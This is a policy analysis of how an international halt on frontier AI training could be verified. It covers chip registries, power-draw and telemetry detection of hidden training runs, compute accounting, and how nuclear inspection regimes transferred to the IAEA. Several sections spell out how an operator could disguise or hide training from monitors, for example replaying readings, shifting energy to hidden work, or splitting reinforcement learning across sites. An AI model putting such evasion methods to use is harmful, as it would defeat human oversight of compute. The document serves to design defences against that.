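Checks that use only identities and bills reveal fairly little. Banks already collect similar ownership details, and cloud companies need usage data to bill their customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers normally keep these records themselves and hand them over when the law requires it, such as under a warrant. Governments might still demand automatic reports about very large training runs. Heim and colleagues also note that privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR mainly protect individuals, so they put fewer limits on data about companies.

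The privacy objection becomes much stronger when officials want to know what a customer is computing. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that oversight of AI training raises serious questions under the First and Fourth Amendments if it requires access to encrypted user data or forces companies to build ways to decrypt it. Lu compares the issue to earlier disputes over encryption backdoors. Except in its exemption for recommender systems, the November rule avoids this problem by relying on ownership and quantity. A halt could not avoid it so easily, because a developer's code and training data are often its most valuable secrets.

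The cost depends mainly on how many customers providers have to check. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but they expect cloud KYC to cost far less because it would involve only a few large providers and customers. Their argument is persuasive for a threshold at the scale of GPT-4 and fairly plausible for one at 758 chips. At 16 chips, university labs and small companies would need checks too, so most of the savings from a high threshold would disappear.

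Governments would also have to pay for enforcement. The US agency that polices money laundering had a 2024 budget of $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. That budget is about half of what the Trump administration requested for all of BIS in 2027. Spending too little could make the rules meaningless. Egan and Heim point out that regulators didn't enforce bank reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was poor until a $500,000 fine against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

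Cloud companies may also lose business to less regulated competitors. Egan and Heim worry that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy would move elsewhere, and the government would see less of what they did. The November rule reduces this risk because it covers American chips in foreign data centers, but it can't stop customers from moving to providers that use Chinese chips. Under a halt that included China, those providers would have to follow the same rules.

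## Telling a prohibited training run from permitted use

Export officials rarely need to know what a chip is computing. A smuggled H200 in Shenzhen adds to China's compute whether it trains a new model or answers customers' questions.

A halt that lets people keep using existing AI depends on telling prohibited training from permitted use. For Scher and colleagues, monitoring a declared chip therefore starts with working out which of the two it is doing.

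Training and inference leave different physical traces. In training, a chip repeatedly runs the model forward on some data, works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Inference, which means running a finished model, takes only the forward pass. In a large training run, the chips also pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. A verifier can look for these traces, or ask the operator what the chips did and check the answer.

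### Logging jobs and repeating some of them

Scher and Thiergart call the second approach "compute accounting". It would work like this:

1. The operator logs every job, with the chips and time it used.
2. The verifier re-runs parts of some jobs and checks that the results match the log.
3. The operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run.

The last step is very demanding at a large site. At the speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, and a run could break the treaty limit with less than 4% of that. To rule that out, the operator would have to account for more than 96% of the chips' time every month. Even then, a cheater could spread the run over several months.

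Re-running a job also requires its code and data, so it would have to happen in a data center that both governments trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Logging how companies use their compute is closer to being put into practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and announces plans for outside evaluators to monitor such figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every frontier company log all its chip-hours and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, which an outside auditor would verify. They concede that the basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

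That would be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to confirm that a company has moved much of its compute from research to serving customers. It would be too inaccurate to enforce a halt, because 6% of the computing time on 10,000 H100s is enough for a banned run every 20 days.

### What inspectors can add

Inspectors could start work immediately, and Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for immature technology. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing access to the chips at first, then reduce inspections if better chips made that possible.

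Inspectors can attach meters that the operator doesn't control, check which machines the cables connect, and interview staff, because looking at a rack doesn't reveal what it is computing. An unfamiliar algorithm in an approved medium-sized run would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

Inspecting a data center to find out what its chips are being used for is far more intrusive than an export inspection, where the inspector mainly has to identify the chips and check that they work. Data centers hold model weights and customers' data, which a rival's inspectors might try to steal.

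### Reading the power supply

Most of the new test results concern electricity. In April 2026, Ansari reported that software could identify AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip-use data, but that nobody had systematically tested it against users who disguised their work. Several groups have since done so:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of the chip's built-in measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second.
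- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but recorded only the declared work, and treated anything that looked different as suspicious.
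- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data center and looked for the regular rise and fall of a training run.

| Study | Test | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
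| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one H200 | Caught all 188 hidden training episodes | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulation only | At least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes | At least 87% of runs over a day |

The built-in measurements are the easiest to collect, and a cloud company could already use them to monitor its customers, because customers don't control the host machine. An operator who owns the machine could replay old readings, so a verifier monitoring a government would need either tamper-proof readings or its own meters.

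Disguising a training run slows it down, which helps the verifier. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The strongest disguise in the data center simulation varied the amount of work in each cycle, and in small training experiments it took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. With that much extra compute, a banned run on 10,000 H100s would take between two and four days instead of 1.2, and the meter would probably detect it on the first day. However, the simulation assumed that the chips train in step, and other work with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

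Kimpson's method is promising because inspectors wouldn't have to anticipate every disguise, but it needs a recording of permitted work that contains no training. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to make sure that the operator didn't train during the recording, and later test the monitor with disguised training runs of their own.

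False alarms are another obstacle. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for unusual activity on many chips at once. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters, so nobody knows yet how well the method would work on a cluster serving many large models.

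### How much computation power readings can hide

A treaty with a FLOP limit also requires an estimate of how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham find that power readings alone give a poor one. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheater can do the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work:

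hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, gave a worst-case bound on hidden work of 116% of the computation the chip could do in the declared format. The bound can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use an 8-bit format, which runs twice as fast as the 16-bit format the operator might declare. This bound assumes that every uncertainty favors the cheater at once, but even a schedule built from the measurements hid at least 41%.

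The bound fell to 5.9% if the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose several other restrictions. This is a large improvement, but if the same share applied to H100s, it would allow about as much cheating as Dean and Larsen's 6%. Power meters would work best alongside job logs and re-running, since each makes the others harder to cheat.

### Limiting the links between chips

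Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished model to answer questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to make large training runs impractical. An operator might keep 128 chips closely connected but give the group only enough outside bandwidth for text, not for training updates.

If such a group produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at four bytes each, it needs a link of only 3.2 megabits a second. One full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes, which would take 44 hours to send over a link of 10 megabits a second.

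Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but they wouldn't need access to the operator's code. The idea suits a halt with a high compute threshold better than it suits MIRI's halt. At the treaty's assumed speed, 128 H100s with no outside link could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 91 days and could break the stricter limit on improving older models in nine days. Under MIRI's limits, inspectors would have to require much smaller groups of chips or also monitor what each group was doing.

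### Security features inside chips

A chip that kept a trustworthy record of its own work would reduce the need for meters and inspectors. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Many small security blocks across the chip**, each counting down an allowance of operations. Ten thousand of them would add less than 1% to the area of an H100, but they would have no single tamper-proof barrier around them.
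- **A separate "guarantee processor"**, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, which would check all instructions and data going in and out. It would be easier to protect, but nobody has shown how much it would slow the chip.
- **The H100's existing performance counters**, which already track operations. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can reach them.

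Ansari says on-chip metering is still at the research stage and cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features. Getting them into enough of the world's chips would take another four years. If companies started in January 2027, the features would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and common between 2032 and 2034.

Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in November 2024 about one version of the guarantee processor, which they thought developers could design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant readings and trustworthy monitoring firmware "do not yet exist". Released features, such as the signed statements in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, help establish a chip's identity and integrity but not what it has computed.

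A halt in the next few years would have to rely mainly on inspectors, logs and external meters, because cryptographic proofs of what a chip computed aren't a ready substitute. According to Kimpson and colleagues, proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and an operator can easily pass one kind of inference proof with a "hollow" model.

### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

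Even an exact count of the operations each chip performed wouldn't show how capable the resulting model was, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. MIRI's draft assumes that this requirement falls threefold a year, but Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that it falls about sixfold. According to Epoch AI, analysts make such estimates by comparing the capabilities of leading models with the compute used to train them, and calculating how much of the improvement the extra compute explains.

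To keep giving the same protection, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall like this:

| Years since the limit was set | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

At 2025 prices, the limit after one year would be about $170,000 of hardware at the slower rate and $80,000 at the faster one. After two or three years, a single H100 would exceed it.

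These numbers may be too pessimistic for small clusters. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10^25. The rates above come from leading models, so a secret project with 16 chips would probably gain less each year.

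Anthropic's recent disclosure shows how much developers can now do with modest amounts of compute. Most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote on December 4, 2026 that some of these had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that some used considerably less, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He also said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. The FLOP total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

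MIRI's limit is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of 10^26, so it would still have blocked most or all of these models. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months, and outsiders may be unable to rule out a secret site of that size. A run at MIRI's limit could also match today's 10^26 models in about four years if algorithms kept improving at the threefold rate, or in about two and a half years at the sixfold rate.

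The disclosure covers "most" of the models, so the strongest may have taken more compute. Replying to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and argued that the effect on agreements depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities need. This is a fair correction, but it offers only limited reassurance about a halt, because Nesov also estimates that newer techniques could produce a model as capable as Fable 5 with about 10^26 FLOP.

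### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also keep every cluster below the limit. If 200 sites, each with 16 H100s, trained one model together without losing speed to coordination, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 3.7 days. Each site would have contributed 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the amount at which monitoring begins under MIRI's draft.

Real sites would be slower, because ordinary internet links can't carry a full set of updates every second. Methods such as DiLoCo reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges results. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that sites of around 5,000 chips could combine for a large run. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers.

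A training run split across several sites still leaves traces at each one. Rahman and Tajdari argue that cloud companies could detect a run split among several providers if each could recognise training on its own machines. In their tests, detection software recognised at least 99.6% of the training spread over several chips, but each test was limited to a single machine with at most eight chips. Nobody would be taking such measurements at an undeclared site with 16 chips, so the people enforcing a halt would have to find it through purchase records, informants and internet traffic.

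### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because most of it can look like ordinary use. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer updates the weights to favour what worked. Making the attempts is inference, and Dean and Larsen count it as inference in their proposed logs.

Training after pretraining can improve a model a great deal. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan used such results to argue against pacing AI development by pretraining measurements alone, since developers might respond with more reinforcement learning.

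A cheater could split reinforcement learning between two sites, running the model's attempts at one and updating its weights at the other. The first site would look much like a chatbot service, and its output would be text, which fits through the narrow link described above. Sending the updated weights back over that link would be slower and could take days for a large model. Gargiulo and Kulp tested full and partial fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, so their detection rates may not apply. A record of where the outputs went would be the most useful evidence. Dean and Larsen's logs would include whether a customer's session fed into training.

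Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate examples produced by a strong one, creates a similar problem. Producing the examples is legal inference under a treaty that permits existing models, and the training may stay below the monitoring threshold. Ansari lists distillation among the ways to get around compute thresholds. It probably threatens a halt less than reinforcement learning does, because it mainly copies abilities that a model already has. But it could put those abilities into models small enough to run on unmonitored hardware.

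### Ways to keep a halt effective

The simplest response is to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that US regulation of large developers start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, IT之家 reports. That tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress at the threefold rate, or a little over one year at the sixfold rate. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the lower threshold could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This trade-off would be much worse for a threshold near 16 chips. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it worked.

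They therefore want to restrict research to slow algorithmic progress. Small yearly gains would give some warning, but a single discovery can bring a much larger one. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

Chip monitoring could help to enforce limits on research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

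(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20%. If its labour and total compute stayed the same, progress would slow by about 42%, which would delay AI development but fall well short of stopping it. To enforce such a limit, auditors would also have to distinguish research that makes AI more capable from other experiments, a distinction that Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define.

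The last option is to monitor inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid this, since they weren't convinced in 2025 that existing models could do much to speed up AI development. That doubt is harder to maintain now. Tadepalli cites a November 2026 report in which the evaluator METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI research over the previous year. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, but even a share that size would mean permitted inference was helping to produce the next generation of models.

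Monitoring inference would require knowing where every copy of a model was running. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside particular data centers and monitoring those data centers closely. This could work for the most capable closed models, whose weights only a few companies hold, but not for models that anyone can download. Monitoring inference would also be more invasive than checking for training, since auditors might have to read users' prompts. Even Dean and Larsen's detailed logs would leave out the transcripts of customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep.

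## Turning export enforcement into a shared verification system

A U.S. system for catching chip smugglers would have many of the parts that a halt would need. But it wouldn't cover American data centers, and China couldn't check it. Only some of the parts would work for anyone other than the government that built them.

### Which parts would carry over

| Component | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
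| Serial numbers | Reusable | They identify a chip no matter who reads them |
| Secret keys inside chips | Reusable after change | A rival can't be sure that the maker kept no copies |
| Sales and shipping records | Reusable | They fix what makers sold and to whom, though they are best for exports |
| Location servers | Reusable after change | Whoever runs them can falsify the results |
| Customer files | Reusable after change | They focus on large customers from a few countries |
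| Auditors | Reusable after change | Their methods carry over, but both countries would need inspectors |
| Legal powers | Mostly missing | Export law doesn't let officials register domestic chips or admit foreign inspectors |
| Checks on what chips compute | Missing | Export officials rarely need them |
| Access to secret sites | Missing | Export inspectors visit addresses that a buyer has declared |

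Past sales records may be the most valuable part, because nobody can recreate them once a company deletes them. Scher and colleagues want chipmakers, including Nvidia and Huawei, and server companies such as Dell to provide records from the previous few years. They suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples rather than every record. The US government would still have to agree to share its own copies. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS and customs officials can see electronic export filings, but that the government withholds them from the public for commercial and security reasons.

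Auditors read serial numbers and test servers the same way whether the aim is to halt AI development or win the AI race, but a halt would need many more auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. If the United States and China each sent two inspectors to every data center above 10 megawatts, they would need a total of 1,340 to 5,300 inspectors, based on the estimate of 335 to 1,325 such sites worldwide.

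The legal gap is wider. BIS can review export documents, fine foreign resellers and cut off their supply, but those powers don't let it make a company in Texas register chips bought in the United States. Export law could even obstruct an inspection, because it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export. A company might therefore need a licence before explaining a chip's security features to a Chinese inspector.

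The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a model for new legislation. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the convention to American companies, and BIS itself helps host international inspectors at private chemical plants. Moving small clusters to shared sites would raise a further problem, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Scher and colleagues accept that compensation might be necessary.

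### Chips inside the United States

The House committee's text of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country". That leaves out most of the world's AI chips. The United States has about 75% of AI supercomputing capacity. If it had the same share of all AI chips, American data centers would have held around 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

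US Executive Order 14110, now revoked, required domestic reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Ansari argues that the order showed such reporting was administratively workable, though nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to cheat.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the threshold is so high. A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations a second at 16-bit speed, or half as many at 8-bit speed. Only a few companies own clusters that large. MIRI's 16-chip threshold, by contrast, would cover many organisations that have never dealt with BIS.

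Congress could begin with a domestic register of large clusters and lower the size threshold later. It could justify the register on export enforcement grounds alone, as a way to expose American front companies. The register would also give Washington something to offer in an exchange with Beijing.

### Chips made in China

Chinese-made chips pose the opposite problem, because only Beijing can supply the records. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export rules, on the grounds that Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. But this legal claim doesn't give BIS any sales records, and Huawei's chips don't communicate with Nvidia's servers.

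The gap is growing as Chinese buyers move away from Nvidia. Analysts expect domestic suppliers to take 90% of China's AI chip market, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, names Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon as the likely leaders. If the 90% forecast is right, a register based on American sales would miss most of the AI chips sold openly in China.

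*China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) includes a projection that Huawei's Ascend line alone could have roughly 60% of the Chinese market by the end of this year. Hart also reports that Biren, another Chinese chip designer, raised its revenue by nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. Inspectors can't get a chip count from either figure, because market share and revenue also depend on prices.

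Chinese chip production is still limited. Huawei has moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but it admits that supply can't keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The chip should go on sale in 2027. Huawei is also exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Huawei sells chips in Malaysia, an American location system could show every Nvidia chip in a data center there but none of the Huawei chips.

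A developer could still break a training ban with slower chips. Hart puts the Ascend 910C at 60% to 70% of an H100's performance when it runs language models. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which Scher and colleagues list as an example of a covered cluster, contains 384 of these chips. If the same ratio held for training, one system would equal 230 to 270 H100s and could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven weeks.

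To cover these chips, China would have to admit inspectors to its factories, as MIRI's draft requires. The inspectors would have to check the rejected dies as well as the finished chips. Suppose a factory makes 600,000 dies in a year and reports that 40% work when 50% do. It could hide 60,000 good dies. If each chip needed two dies and had 60% of an H100's speed, the 30,000 hidden chips could finish a banned training run in about 16 hours.

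Inspectors could test dies themselves and watch the factory destroy the rejects. They could also count stacks of high-bandwidth memory, since a factory that hid finished chips would have to hide the memory in them too. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies make almost all AI chips is ending, so these arrangements will become harder to negotiate and staff as Chinese production spreads.

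### Chips that smugglers have hidden

Neither government has a full record of the smuggled chips in China. American records show a false buyer in another country, and the real owner has good reason not to report the chips. If Beijing ordered all owners to register their chips, some would worry that the list would reach Washington and expose their suppliers. The United States would want to use the list that way, because a serial number from a server in Shenzhen could lead investigators to the broker who sold it.

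Registration would therefore probably need an amnesty. The United States could promise not to prosecute or blacklist anyone on the basis of a declaration made before a deadline, while still prosecuting new smuggling. Export officials might resist this concession. But the smuggled chips are already in China, and under a halt, finding them would matter more than punishing the people who moved them.

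Scher and colleagues would add financial incentives. Governments could buy chips, including broken ones at a lower price, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to monitored sites.

Each government has half of the information needed to check the result. Nvidia and the server makers know the serial numbers of the chips they sold, and Chinese inspectors can read the numbers on the chips they find. Comparing the lists would show which missing chips the inspectors had found. Private set intersection, the cryptographic method cloud companies could use to find shared customers, would let the two governments find the matches without revealing the rest of their lists.

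An amnesty would make the search much smaller, but inspectors would still need ways to look for secret sites. If owners declared 90% of the 663,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate, about 66,000 would stay hidden, and a cluster of that size could finish a banned run in just over four hours.

### Keys and servers that neither side controls alone

Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence. Avellar and Grunewald assume that chipmakers would also set up the trusted servers for a wider location system. That assumption is reasonable for catching smugglers, because Nvidia's American staff have little to gain from helping a broker in Singapore hide chips from BIS. But China would have no reason to trust Nvidia's reports about American data centers.

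The location servers are the easy part, since each government could run its own network. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, well above IAPS's estimate for a modest software-only version. Two networks would cost at most $25 million a year, less than 6% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS in 2027.

Private keys are a harder problem because a government might demand copies from a manufacturer on its territory, while a smuggler has to break into a chip to copy its key. If the US government had copies of Nvidia's keys, ordinary computers in a declared data center could answer China's challenges while the real chips trained a model somewhere else. The United States would have the same concern about China getting Huawei's keys.

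One solution is for each new chip to generate its own key and for inspectors from both countries to watch the maker record the public code used to check the chip's signatures. Older chips could get a separate security processor, an option Scher and Thiergart discuss. Both countries would have to examine the processor's design and seal it to the server so that moving it to another machine would leave marks.

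Ansari argues that hardware for verifying treaties should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces, because no device can resist a determined government forever. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes this approach, using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

Putting one seal on every rack of AI chips would take about 278,000 seals, 12 times as many as the IAEA uses, even if all 20 million chips were in racks of 72, the largest common size. Inspectors could save work by sealing rooms and cable ducts instead, but then they would have to trust that they had found every way out.

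Each government should also hold its own copy of the registry. The Coalition Technical Body in MIRI's draft could keep one copy and give one to each government, with every party signing its own changes. Neither government could then alter an old entry without the other noticing. BIS could build its own registry in this format from the start, even if nobody outside the US government could read it yet.

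### Inspecting sites that nobody has declared

Iraq's nuclear programme shows the risk of relying on declared sites. Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections, but the agency missed the country's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Avellar and Grunewald blame this partly on routine inspections of known facilities. The agency has since looked at a country's nuclear activity as a whole, including evidence from outside the declared sites.

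An export system would start with the same weakness, because its pings, audits and return requests cover only chips on a known list. A government that wanted to cheat would account for those chips and build its secret cluster from unlisted ones. The two countries would therefore have to combine the register with satellite images, electricity records, informants and a right to visit suspicious buildings.

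Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China can veto such a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. MIRI's council would have only two members, so a similar rule would in effect let either country order an inspection of the other.

A quota on inspections might make them easier to accept. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles at first allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to make 20 short-notice inspections each a year, but only at sites on an agreed list. A chip agreement could give each country a few visits a year to any site, with no veto, and require consent for any others. Even five visits a year would make a cheating government worry about every secret site it had.

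### Protecting trade secrets and military sites

Fear of espionage has blocked inspections before. Belfield recounts that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about losing trade secrets. AI companies have at least as much to lose, since a rival that copied a model's weights could get most of the benefit of an expensive training run.

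Belfield suggests inspecting only the largest clusters and randomly chosen chips or racks, and checking them only for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield also describes sending cryptographic challenges to random chips to test whether they are busy, without revealing anything about the work itself to an auditor.

These methods protect most of what a company wants to hide, but a halt would sometimes require companies to reveal more. Inspectors who approve training runs under MIRI's draft would see the code and data. They could examine them on site under supervision, but couldn't take away storage devices or data. These precautions are sensible, though they can't stop an inspector from remembering a useful technique.

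The draft requires inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement, but it also forbids the Technical Body to withhold any information from Washington or Beijing, so both governments would get any secret the body learned. The safest rule would be to collect less. For example, the two governments could receive chip counts, locations and total use for every site, while customer names stayed with the cloud company unless the numbers were inconsistent.

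Military and intelligence data centers are the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues would let them rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Inspections could borrow from the missile treaty, under which inspectors watched the perimeter of a former missile factory and checked large vehicles leaving it, without entering the plant. At a data center, inspectors could measure the power going in and the data going in and out. But each country would fear a secret government project most, so every exemption would protect the sites where cheating was most likely.

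### How nuclear safeguards moved to an international agency

The United States has handed over an inspection system before. After Congress opened nuclear technology to foreign customers in 1954, the United States supplied reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements in which buyers promised to use them peacefully and let American officials inspect them. In 1963, it began transferring these inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

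| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1955 | The first bilateral agreements take effect |
| 1957 | Governments found the IAEA |
| 1961 | The agency adopts its first inspection rules, for small reactors only |
| 1962 | The United States opens four of its own small reactors to the agency |
| 1963 | Japan, the United States and the agency sign the first transfer agreement |
| 1970 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect |
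| 1971 | India's American-supplied reactors at Tarapur come under a transfer agreement |
| 1980 | An agreement opening American civilian facilities to the agency takes effect |

The transfer gave the agency the job of inspecting American-supplied equipment and material, along with the lists of what to inspect. The United States and its customer told the agency about new shipments, and the agency kept an inventory. The United States suspended its own right to inspect while the agency did the work, but could resume inspections if the agency stopped.

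BIS could follow this example by suspending its own checks on chips in Malaysia, for instance, while an international body inspected the chips. BIS would keep its legal powers in reserve. Exporters would send the body the records they already send to BIS. Malaysia might prefer this because the inspectors would no longer answer to a foreign government.

Taiwan couldn't easily sign a treaty alongside China, but the IAEA still inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar agreement for Taiwan's chip factories.

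The transfer was slow even though the agency had American support. The first agreement came six years after the agency's founding, and the one with India took another eight. Belfield notes that the agency's model agreement for full inspections came thirteen years after its founding. There is much less time to act on chips, because at the current growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the world's computing capacity would grow almost 18-fold during a three-year delay.

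The nuclear comparison also fails because Japan and India were customers that had already agreed to inspections in exchange for American supplies. The transfer changed who inspected them, but it did not make the Soviet Union open its facilities, and American military sites stayed closed even after 1980. A halt would have to start with the two leading powers, which the nuclear system covered last and only in part.

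The superpowers also shared an interest in nuclear inspections that they don't share in a halt to AI development. The Soviet Union at first opposed IAEA inspections but began to support them in 1963, because both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while keeping their own. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement to keep chips away from terrorists. A halt would require both countries to give up AI development that they want for themselves.

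Finally, even if the inventory were transferred perfectly, inspectors would still have to check separately what the chips were doing, because a chip can break a training ban without leaving its rack. By contrast, inspectors could learn a good deal by weighing nuclear material, since a country that secretly made a bomb had to take some out of the declared stock or produce more elsewhere.

### Converting the system in stages

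Scher and colleagues and Belfield each describe a gradual path. Scher and colleagues present theirs as a hypothetical scenario, while Belfield's leads to the Secure Chips Agreement. The table leaves out two later stages of MIRI's path, which concern making superintelligence safe:

| Step | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China track hardware and make limited declarations | The United States and its allies give chips unique IDs and register them |
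| 2 | The two countries exchange confidential annual reports, including data center locations, and announce large training runs | Sellers keep a chain of custody, and auditors make random checks |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to verify chip use | New chips must have security features |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect | Countries that reject international safety rules lose access to advanced chips |

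Belfield's phases are a good way to build the tools, but the United States and its allies could complete every phase, and end up with an excellent registry, without exchanging any records with China. Belfield thinks the agency overseeing the safety rules would probably consist of US allies, because of hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to export controls, and fear of Chinese espionage.

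MIRI's staged plan includes China from the start. The declarations would require much less trust than inspections, and rivals have exchanged similar information before. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the classified locations of their strategic weapons. Satellites can already find the largest data centers, so declaring those first would reveal little and let each country test the other's honesty.

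The two paths could run together if both governments were willing to negotiate. A practical order would be:

1. The United States registers large domestic clusters, and China does the same.
2. They exchange national totals, then the locations of their largest sites, and compare these with satellite images and sales records.
3. Each opens one or two commercial data centers for a joint trial, as the United States did with its four small reactors in 1962. Inspectors test seals, servers and methods of protecting secrets.
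4. Both countries run location servers, begin an amnesty for smuggled chips and lower the threshold for registration.
5. Inspectors enter chip factories and gain the right to visit undeclared sites before the training ban takes effect.

The first three steps would be useful even if the talks failed, because each government would know more about the other's capacity and about which methods worked. The fourth would reduce the United States' power to punish smugglers, so Washington would probably want to see real Chinese declarations first.

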